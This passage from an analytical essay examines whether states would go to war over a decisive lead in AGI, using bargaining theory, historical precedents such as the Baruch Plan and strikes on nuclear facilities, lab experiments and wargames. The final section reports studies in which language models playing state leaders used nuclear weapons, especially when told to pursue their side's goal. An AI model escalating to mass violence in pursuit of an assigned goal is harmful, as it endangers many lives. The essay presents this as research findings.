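Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which would make the leader the more likely attacker. The same commitment problem can explain this. Suppose two states are competing over ten periods, each worth 1. The only state with AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war that would reduce its payoff by 1, so fighting now is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If it waits, it gets all of the first period, but its rival then catches up and they split the other nine equally, so peace is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. It attacks unless the rival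 can credibly promise it about 78% of those nine periods, which the rival cannot do because it will be equally strong by then.

If the leader might attack to keep its monopoly, a laggard cannot make itself safe just by tolerating the leader's project and might have to give up its own as well. But war with a nuclear-armed rival would cost the leader far more than 1, and in this example the leader would not attack if the cost were above 3.5.

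We can learn little from past wars about how governments would react to a shift this large. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid shifts in economic power as exceedingly rare. States have attacked rivals to stop them from getting nuclear weapons, and those attacks are a closer comparison.

### What money may not buy

Governments care about independence as well as income, and they may value it far more than any income they would lose. Fearon's theory allows for this because it measures the cost of war relative to the value of what is at stake. Suppose the laggard values control at 3 per period instead of 1. War is then worth 9 minus its cost, and peace at most 3, so the laggard fights even when war costs 5, a level at which it previously submitted. Patell and Guest think adversaries of the United States could accept the risk of nuclear war for the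 same reason, if they believed the alternative threatened their survival as states.

A state might even fight a war it expects to lose. Fearon suggests that small states and groups, such as Finland against the Soviet Union, sometimes do this to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. This makes sense if the stronger side will still find conquest costly next time. It makes much less sense against a leader with a decisive strategic advantage, which would have no reason to care about such a reputation.

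A state's rulers may also have more to lose from subordination than the state does. Powell models a government that takes most of the benefits while it is in power. Suppose it gets 90% of what the state has while it rules and 10% if it is ousted. The state has a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the stakes. Winning would give the government a 90% chance of staying in power, while accepting subordination would give it only a 30% chance. The state as a whole should accept any offer of at least 24% of the stakes, and the rival would offer up to 44%. But the government needs about 58% to match what it expects from fighting, so it goes to war. A promise that protected the country but left its rulers likely to fall would not satisfy them.

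It is hard to compensate a state for lost status because status is relative. If a country wants to be the leading power in its region, making everyone richer does not help, since its rival still moves ahead of it. The stronger state could offer symbols of equal rank, but a state that wanted real equality would know that these depended on the stronger state's permission. Not every government ranks status this high, however. Many states today accept a much stronger ally's protection and the loss of status that comes with it.

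The laggard may also fight because it trusts the leader's current government but not later ones. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A country's aims change when its officials do, and an official who would never have considered conquest might be tempted once it became easy. In the worked example, suppose there is a 10% chance in each later period that a new government will end the payments for good. The promise of 6% is then worth 0.33 instead of 0.54, so the laggard fights. A promise of just over 9% would be enough to prevent war. Doubts about the leader's future aims therefore mean it must promise more, but it can still promise enough if each government is likely to honour the deal.

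What Patell and Guest call the power shift problem is hard to solve with a larger promise, because a state's behavior while others can resist it is weak evidence of how it will behave once they can't. A government that planned to exploit its dominance could act with restraint until it was dominant. Fear of embarrassment might not hold it back either, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Patell and Guest discuss ways to make such promises harder to break, including technical limits on the leader's own AI.

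It may also be unclear whose promise counts. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way will not be reassured by a government that promises restraint while its companies race ahead.

### Whether abundance would make a small share enough

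Some writers think AI could produce so much wealth that states would have little reason to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues cite the engineer Eric Drexler for the idea that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. If total output grows enormously, even a small share is worth more than everything a state has today, and the state has little reason to risk that share for a bigger one.

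Suppose the leader and the laggard each produce 100 today, and the winner will control all future output while the loser is left with 1. Suppose also that a state values every tenfold increase in output equally, so going from 100 to 1,000 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

Without growth, total output is 200 and a 1% share is 2. A laggard with a 30% chance of winning a war would rather fight for all 200 than accept this, at least if fighting cost nothing. If AI makes total output 1,000 times larger, a 1% share is 2,000, which is 20 times the 100 the laggard has today. The laggard now strongly prefers the 1% share to a 30% chance of 200,000 and a 70% chance of being left with 1. The leader should also be happy with this deal, since it would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 100%.

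Abundance could therefore make an agreement easier. A small share would be good enough for the laggard, and the leader would lose so little by giving it up that even a slight penalty for cheating could be enough to make it comply. Rendall and colleagues add that AI might help countries make binding commitments, though this could serve coercion as well as cooperation.

This argument is weak because a share is worth nothing if the laggard can't enforce it. If a broken promise would leave the laggard with 1, it should accept the 1% only if it is at least 48% confident that the leader will keep its promise. Offering more does not help much, since the laggard would still need to be about 32% confident if the leader promised half of all future output. No offer would be large enough if the laggard had no confidence in the promise.

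The leader could also have reasons to withhold even a tiny share. An economy 20 times larger than the laggard's today could pay for many weapons, so a leader that cared about its security might want to control how the laggard spent the money. It would then be offering wealth without independence, which a state concerned about sovereignty would reject. Rendall and colleagues also cite Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI cannot end scarcity. Things such as territory and political influence would remain limited however fast the economy grew.

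The wealth from transformative AI does most to make a settlement possible when the weaker state can still enforce it. A state with secure nuclear weapons could accept a small share of a vast economy and still make it dangerous for the leader to stop paying. Without such weapons, it would have to trust the leader or rely on others for protection, however generous the offer.

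## What history shows about unequal offers and preventive attacks

Stronger states have made unequal offers to weaker rivals, and some have attacked rivals to stop them from catching up. The closest precedents involve battleships and nuclear weapons. They provide a rough test of bargaining theory's prediction that a weaker state will accept an unequal deal only while it can make the stronger state keep it.

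### The naval ratio of 1922

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. The treaty they signed in Washington in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

Japan had asked for 70% of the American total instead of 60%. Naval planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about 1.5 times the defender's strength. At 70%, the American fleet would have been 1.43 times as large as Japan's, and at 60% it was 1.67 times as large. The Americans held out for 60% partly because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew Japan would settle for it.

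Japan's alternative was an arms race against a much larger economy, which would probably have left it with less than 60%. The treaty also gave Japan some protection, because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in most of their western Pacific territories, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. This made it hard for either fleet to fight near Japan. Japan could rely on these promises because battleships and bases take years to build and are difficult to hide, so it would have had time to respond if either power had cheated.

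The treaty held for 14 years, although many Japanese officers considered the ratio a humiliation. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted limits on smaller warships over the objections of the naval staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it walked out of the next naval conference when the other powers refused to grant it equality.

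The ratio alone does not explain this, because the terms for battleships were the same as in 1922. Japan had since conquered Manchuria, and the people who now shaped its policy wanted an empire that the treaty fleet could not protect. A deal can therefore collapse because the weaker state's aims change, even if the stronger state keeps its promises.

Leaving the treaty did not improve Japan's position for long. In 1940 the US Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70%. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet had about 70% of American strength in late 1941 and would have 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. An American oil embargo gave Japan another reason to hurry. In December 1941 it attacked Pearl Harbor, starting a war that ended in its defeat and occupation. This is the clearest modern case of a laggard attacking a leader because it expected to fall further behind.

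### The Baruch Plan

The United States made a more unequal offer in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and every plant able to make material for bombs. The authority could inspect any country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until these controls were working.

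Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had its bombs. Even after the United States disarmed, it would have known how to build new bombs, while the Soviet Union would never have tested one. Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that states destroy all nuclear weapons within three months and settle the details of control later. Washington refused for a similar reason. Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm.

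Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and neither could guarantee what it would do afterwards. The Soviet Union also had a good alternative to an agreement, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

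It is unclear whether a better sequence of steps would have saved the plan. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have given up the bomb in exchange for any promise, because he expected to have his own within a few years. A state with no prospect of catching up might have considered the offer more seriously, but it would also have had less power to make the United States disarm.

### A monopoly that did not become dominance

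Some people in the West wanted to use threats to impose international control. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the United States and its allies should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give in, but thought that if Stalin did not, a war while only one side had the bomb would be less terrible than a later war between two nuclear powers.

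The American government never made this threat, and its nuclear monopoly gave it surprisingly little control over Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and in June 1948 blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but it ended the blockade by flying in supplies for almost a year.

Historians give several reasons why the monopoly achieved so little:

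- **Few weapons.** The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Assembling one took a large team about two days, and only about 30 bombers could carry them.
- **Doubtful results.** A military study in May 1949 estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.
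- **No sense of urgency.** In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought mid-1953 the most likely date for one.
- **Restraint.** Truman regarded the bomb as a weapon of last resort, and an unprovoked attack would have been hard to justify to a public that had just finished a world war.

Stalin also behaved as if the bomb did not frighten him, and kept his challenges too small to be worth a nuclear war. Avey (2019) argues in *Tempting Fate* that the drawbacks of using nuclear weapons let weaker states make such limited challenges. From 1945 to 2010, by one count, nuclear states fought 16 wars against states without nuclear weapons, nearly as many as the 19 wars in which neither side had them.

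The lesson for AI depends on which of these reasons mattered most. A state with ASI might not face a shortage like the one in the 1940s, because it could copy software quickly, though it would still need factories and weapons. Restraint and the political consequences of aggression would also hold back an AI leader, but only if its government cared about them. Because all these reasons favoured caution at the same time, the case cannot show what a government with 1,000 bombs and no fear for Western Europe would have done.

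In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares America's lead in AI with its former atomic monopoly, but admits the analogy is imperfect. Ferguson thinks American leaders now show far less restraint than Truman did, and that China might therefore act before the United States can use its advantage. China's most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips.

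### The bargain most states accepted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is openly unequal. It recognizes the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) as nuclear powers. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

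Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *The IAEA Solution*, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The paper partly credits the promise of technology, which it considers easier to believe than a promise of money. A laggard that receives knowledge stays close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep honouring the deal. The same knowledge can also help states that want weapons. India made the material for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use.

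The nuclear powers' promise to disarm has been less reliable. They have dismantled many weapons since the Cold War, but Ferguson counts about 12,300 warheads in the world and says the number is rising as China builds more. Most members have stayed in the treaty anyway. Many never wanted a bomb, or had a nuclear-armed ally that promised to defend them. Each also benefits when its neighbours don't build nuclear weapons.

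Most of the states that refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced enemies and did not trust anyone else to protect them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Ukraine's experience gives such states a reason for their mistrust. In the 1990s it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, which it had never fully controlled, in exchange for reactor fuel and a Russian, American and British pledge to respect its borders. *The IAEA Solution* names Ukraine as a country that civilian assistance helped persuade to give up nuclear weapons. But Russia broke its pledge when it seized Crimea in 2014, and it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

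The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence that China would accept a lasting American lead in AI. The Soviet Union and China, the two strongest rivals of the United States, were among the five states the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons, so neither had to accept inferior status. A treaty that let both the United States and China keep advanced AI while restricting everyone else would be a closer parallel.

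### American plans against China

China was much weaker than the United States when it began to build a nuclear bomb. Mao Zedong authorized the project in January 1955, during a crisis over islands near Taiwan, because he thought that even a few weapons would raise China's standing. The Soviet Union promised help, including a sample bomb, but stopped helping before it delivered the bomb or the key equipment for a plutonium plant.

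President Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace the options his officials considered. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, ranging from propaganda to sabotage, blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They also discussed inducements such as trade, food aid and membership of international organizations. But the United States did not recognize the government in Beijing, so China had little reason to expect that giving up the bomb would make it safer.

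The chiefs concluded that open military force was unrealistic unless the Soviet Union cooperated or at least approved. China might retaliate, and even if it signed a test ban under pressure, it might not comply. In July 1963 Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to ask whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could deliver 300 to 500 men to sites so deep inside China without being shot down.

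Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, argued that a nuclear China would not be a major threat. He also warned that an attack might miss some facilities and that China could rebuild the rest (Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed unprovoked action by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb a month later. The bomb used uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium and had mistaken a uranium fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor.

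The feared consequences did not follow. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the bomb did not lead it to attack its neighbours. This case suggests that a government strongly tempted to attack may still decide against it when it is unsure of success and has no partner. But a few Chinese bombs were not going to end American dominance, and a government that expected a rival's ASI to end its own dominance would have much more to lose by waiting.

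### Osirak and Iran

Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Israel had offered Iraq nothing in return for restraint. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of the reactor, but this did not reassure Israel. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that an Iraqi bomb would lead to another Holocaust.

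The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France then refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme further. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that the attack backfired. Iraq had wanted the reactor to build expertise rather than to make plutonium for bombs. After the raid, Iraq began a more determined effort to get nuclear weapons and was close to success when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

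Other attacks have had mixed results. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme modestly, while wartime strikes were less effective because attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The strikes that caused delay came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack was hardest to justify under international law.

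Unlike Iraq, Iran had received an offer and accepted it, agreeing in 2015 to limit its uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war. The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026. As Ferguson describes, Iran, though the weaker side, responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz to shipping with threats, mines and a few drone strikes, and in June 2026 the United States still could not reopen it without unacceptable losses.

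The attacks damaged Iran's facilities but also ended most outside knowledge of them. Inspectors have not had access to key sites since June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported in June that inspections would restart after the two sides signed an outline agreement to end the war, but by November the UN nuclear agency was still asking to return. Its last estimate, reported in Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*, was that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency cannot confirm how much remains and does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan.

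Some Iranian politicians have concluded that the bargain was worthless. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* quotes their argument that accepting inspections brought no security and only helped enemies find targets. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that parliament was considering both a change in nuclear doctrine and withdrawal from the treaty. However, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has said that Iran remains committed to not building nuclear weapons, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. It is too early to tell whether the attacks prevented an Iranian bomb or made one more likely, but they have already made it harder for anyone to offer a rival safety in return for inspections.

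### Which programmes states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked or seriously considered attacking nuclear facilities. States were more likely to attack or consider it if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. In 2020, other researchers reran the analysis with the same data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict, 2.84 with a standard error of 1.01. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very probably real but its size is uncertain.

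The analysis also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers, according to a 2009 version by Fuhrmann and Kreps. Individual cases suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States decided against bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because of the military consequences it expected, and that India did not attack Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. With so few attacks to analyze, a statistical test could easily miss such an effect.

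*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) shows how far such findings can be trusted. It judged an attack on Iran less likely than the media implied, mainly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. That forecast was wrong, but the attack was consistent with the paper's theory, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024, the year before the war. The paper also warned that Iran's sites were too scattered, and possibly too well hidden, for bombing to work well.

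All the targets in the statistical study lacked nuclear weapons. States have rarely attacked the nuclear facilities of a country that already had the bomb. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's facilities during their border conflict in 1969, and Libya looked for partners for a raid on Israel's Dimona reactor in 1981. None of these attacks happened. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, but they landed far from it.

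This record makes open attacks on American or Chinese data centres look unlikely, since both countries have nuclear weapons. Secret sabotage may be more tempting because it is easier to deny. Attackers have killed Iranian nuclear scientists and tampered with the software that controlled Iran's centrifuges.

The attackers in the best-known peacetime cases were also stronger than their targets. By most accounts, Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and both the United States and Israel had them when they bombed Iran. These cases fit the argument that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. They are weak evidence of what a state that is behind would do, and Japan in 1941 is a better guide to that.

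### How far the analogies reach

The cases are few and not independent. Iran spread out its facilities after seeing Iraq's attacked, and both North Korea and Iran have watched how other countries fared after giving up weapons programmes. The two dozen attacks and near-attacks may therefore provide much weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

People who write about AI also choose these cases because they look relevant, and they know how each one ended. The Baruch Plan seems doomed now partly because it failed. There are fewer records of weaker states quietly accepting a rival's lead, or of governments that never thought of attacking, so a list of famous crises will make both refusal and attack look more common than they are.

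The most important difference from AI is that states could count the earlier weapons, or at least the facilities that produced them. Battleships were visible, and making a nuclear bomb required uranium or plutonium and large plants. Even so, American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet test and the material in China's first bomb. A treaty on AI capabilities would be much harder to check than the naval limits were, because inspectors can't count improvements in algorithms.

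Nuclear weapons also did not help their owners invent better weapons at an ever faster rate. The United States did not use its lead to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, which ended the American monopoly after four years. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a laggard might have no comparable chance to catch up. In that case, the leader would have a greater opportunity, and the laggard more to fear, than the history of nuclear weapons suggests.

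## What laboratory experiments and wargames show

Experimenters can recreate a conflict on a small scale and change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with the crises of the nuclear age. They give people money to divide, let one side grow stronger and count how often the other side fights. Wargames are more realistic but less controlled. Researchers present officials and specialists with an invented AI crisis and record what they recommend.

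### Refusing an unequal offer

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero. In experiments run in many countries since the 1980s, proposers typically offer 40% to 50%, and responders refuse about half of the offers below 20%. A responder who refuses 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to stop the proposer from getting 80.

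If governments rejected unfair offers as people do in the ultimatum game, a leader would have to offer a laggard more than the laggard could expect to gain from a war. But refusals become rarer as the sum grows, and hardly anyone refuses when several months' pay is at stake. The game also ends after one answer, so a refusal can show that the responder resents an unfair split, but not that they fear what the proposer will demand later, which is the laggard's main worry in bargaining theory.

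A responder can sometimes do better by committing in advance to reject low offers, much as a lagging state might announce that it would fight rather than submit. Chlass and Miettinen (2025) gave responders this power in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*. In theory, it puts them in the proposer's position, because the other side must then take what is left. Responders in the experiment did commit, but they demanded less than the theory predicts.

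### When one side is about to grow stronger

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested Fearon's account of preventive war on 72 students in 2009. Two anonymous players divided a resource worth $1 in every period. One proposed a split, and the other accepted it or fought. A fight cost each player 20 cents, and the winner kept the whole resource from then on. The player who answered the offer had a 70% chance of winning a fight in the first period, but only a 30% chance from the second period on. After each period, a computer decided at random whether the game continued, with a 70% chance of continuing for half of the students and a 30% chance for the other half.

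When the game is likely to continue, the declining player should fight at once, because fighting is worth $2.13 on average and peace is worth at most $1.56, even if the opponent hands over the entire first dollar. When the game will probably end soon, fighting is worth only 80 cents, and an opening offer of 73 cents is enough to prevent a fight.

The students played eleven opponents, then repeated all the matches. In the second set, declining players rejected 63% of opening offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it was not. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.08, one-sided), and there was no real difference in the first set. The gap was much clearer for offers of at least 70 cents, which declining players in the second set rejected 61% and 35% of the time, respectively.

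The theory predicts that everyone fights when the future is long and nobody does when it is short. Players did fight more when the future was long, but the difference was smaller than predicted. With a long future, declining players accepted more than a third of the offers, although fighting would have paid them more on average. With a short future, offers in the second set averaged 63 cents, so many of the rejections were sensible responses to offers that were too low.

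Only 34 of the 396 opening offers in the second set were below half, and players rejected almost all of these low offers. A player who cared only about money would have rejected them too, so the rejections need not reflect the pride that people show in the ultimatum game.

Experience may lead people to play closer to what the theory predicts. Tingley repeated the long-future version with students on a game theory course. Those who played after a lecture on repeated games were about 9% more likely to reject the opening offer, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

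### When the winner keeps the prize

In Tingley's game, a player fights because its power is about to decline. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) removed the decline and found that two equal rivals would still fight if the winner permanently eliminated the loser.

In one experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a game in pairs. In each round a pair has 100 points to share, and each player must spend 30 to stay armed. If both choose to settle, each is left with 20 points per round. If either chooses to fight, 30 points are destroyed and the computer picks the winner at random. The winner ends the round 40 points ahead and the loser 30 points behind. In any later rounds the winner gets all 100 points and no longer has to spend any on arms, while the loser gets nothing. Players choose only once, knowing the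 chance of a further round.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Players should fight when the chance of another round is above one third. Most participants moved in that direction, and 39 of the 72 followed the predicted pattern strictly. But more than a quarter of choices were to fight when fighting would lose points on average, and about a third were to settle when settling gave up nearly half of the expected points.

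Peace also broke down faster than the share of peaceful choices fell, because either player could start a fight alone. When the chance of another round was 75%, a third of all choices were still peaceful, but only 8% of pairs settled. A cautious government has the same problem if its rival is not cautious.

This is the closest that laboratory work comes to a decisive strategic advantage, since the loser can never compete again. However, the fight destroys less than a third of one round's prize and nothing afterwards. With a 50% chance of another round, fighting would no longer be worthwhile if it destroyed more than 60 of the first round's 100 points, and a nuclear war would destroy much of the later prize as well. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on this experiment, argues that cooperation is more likely when heavier arming makes fights more destructive.

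### Promises, hidden weapons and first strikes

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2023), in *Preventive wars*, looked for conditions that keep a rising and a declining power at peace. In each of the two stages of their game, the rising player makes an offer and the declining player accepts it or fights. Between the stages, the odds of winning shift towards the rising player.

Several results match the theory closely. Participants fought less when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could commit to a future offer. War almost disappeared when the costs of fighting were high and the rising player's first offer was large enough. This supports the view that high costs of war prevent an attack most reliably when the leader is also generous.

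Letting the players communicate also reduced war, even though in theory a promise that the rising player can freely break should not reassure anyone. The participants apparently trusted such promises more than the theory assumes, perhaps because students in a laboratory tend to keep their word. It would be risky to expect the same of a government that had just become dominant.

Repeated interaction also reduced war, which seems to contradict Tingley. The results probably differ because Tingley's players met a new anonymous opponent each time, so nobody could build a reputation for keeping promises. Two states can build such a reputation over decades, but a leading state that expected to stay dominant permanently would have less use for it.

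The same three economists had earlier studied surprise attack in *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021). In their game, two players earn money over many rounds and can spend some of it on weapons. Whoever has more weapons can pay to strike, which destroys almost all of the victim's future earnings and its ability to strike back. A balance of power kept the peace, and deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's weapons, presumably because they could not tell whether they were ahead.

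That result fits the race models in which public information about capabilities makes a decisive race more dangerous. It also raises a problem for inspections, because inspectors who confirm that a rival is weaker may also show that an attack would work. The finding depends on a rule that the stronger side wins outright. Nuclear-armed states can retaliate even when they are behind, so revealing a gap between them should be less dangerous.

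A declining state can also try to slow its rival's rise by economic means, as the United States has done with chip export controls. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, registered an experiment on this option. In their model, trade makes both sides richer but helps the rising power catch up faster. They predict that war is most likely at a medium level of trade, where power shifts quickly but sanctions are too weak to matter. With more trade, the threat of sanctions should restrain the rising side. The registration reports no results.

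### Specialists in an invented AI crisis

AI does not appear in any of the laboratory games. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about possible AI futures, is the best-known attempt to simulate an AI race directly. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. They report that races destabilised the simulated world, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and that the interests of companies and their governments were hard to align.

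Forty-three games is a large number for this field, but the evidence consists of patterns that the facilitators noticed. They did not compare games with a winner-take-all prize to games without one, so the exercise cannot show how much the size of the prize mattered. People who design a game about the dangers of racing may also build those dangers into its rules.

RAND runs shorter exercises in which players act as senior American officials and recommend a response to the president. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to roughly 13 players per two-hour run. RAND has now run hundreds of these exercises.

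*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a winner-take-all race. In six runs, players learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted the government's support.

Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage advised a more aggressive response, even if this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

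These results support the race models' claim that behaviour depends on how a government ranks defeat against disaster. But RAND did not assign the beliefs at random. A player who already distrusted China may have been more likely both to expect a lasting advantage and to recommend an aggressive response, so the expectation may not have caused the recommendation. Nobody played China, so the exercise cannot show whether Beijing would have accepted an understanding.

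In a different scenario, China used disinformation to stir up American anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on societal warfare covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. The players struggled to decide in time who was responsible, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. The designers wrote China's campaign into the scenario, so the games are not evidence that China would attempt one.

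### Would people order a strike?

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports on 42 volunteers from a chat channel for readers of the LessWrong forum. About half of them imagined being the American president and learning that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military. In the scenario, their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with every available capability. About eight people, or 38% of those who read the scenario, authorised the strike.

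The scenario pushed readers towards a strike. It offered no alternatives, gave no prospect of better intelligence and did not mention Chinese retaliation, although China has nuclear weapons, yet a majority still refused. Readers of the scenario also thought the two countries were more likely to cooperate one day. They put the chance of a joint pause in AI development within a century at 19%, compared with 13% among people who had not read it.

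The increase in hopes for cooperation may have been a product of the small sample. A later experiment using a similar scenario with 40 Americans did not change their attitudes to cooperation, which were already favourable. However, 90% of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20% of liberals. The groups were tiny, but a large divide would fit earlier research that Tingley cites, which found more support for preventive war among conservatives. Tingley's students leaned liberal, so officials might have fought more often. If the divide is real, a government's response to a rival's breakthrough could depend on who is in office.

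### Language models as rival states

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders of rival states, which makes it easy to run the same crisis many times. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, put leading models in command during simulated nuclear crises. In 95% of the simulations, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield.

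League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same. They had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players chose their own aims and avoided war, but there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

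Changing the goal therefore had a larger effect than changing the balance of forces. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they point out that their players could make any move they liked, while Payne's also differed by choosing from a menu. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. Other analysts blame the models' training data, which contain far more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis.

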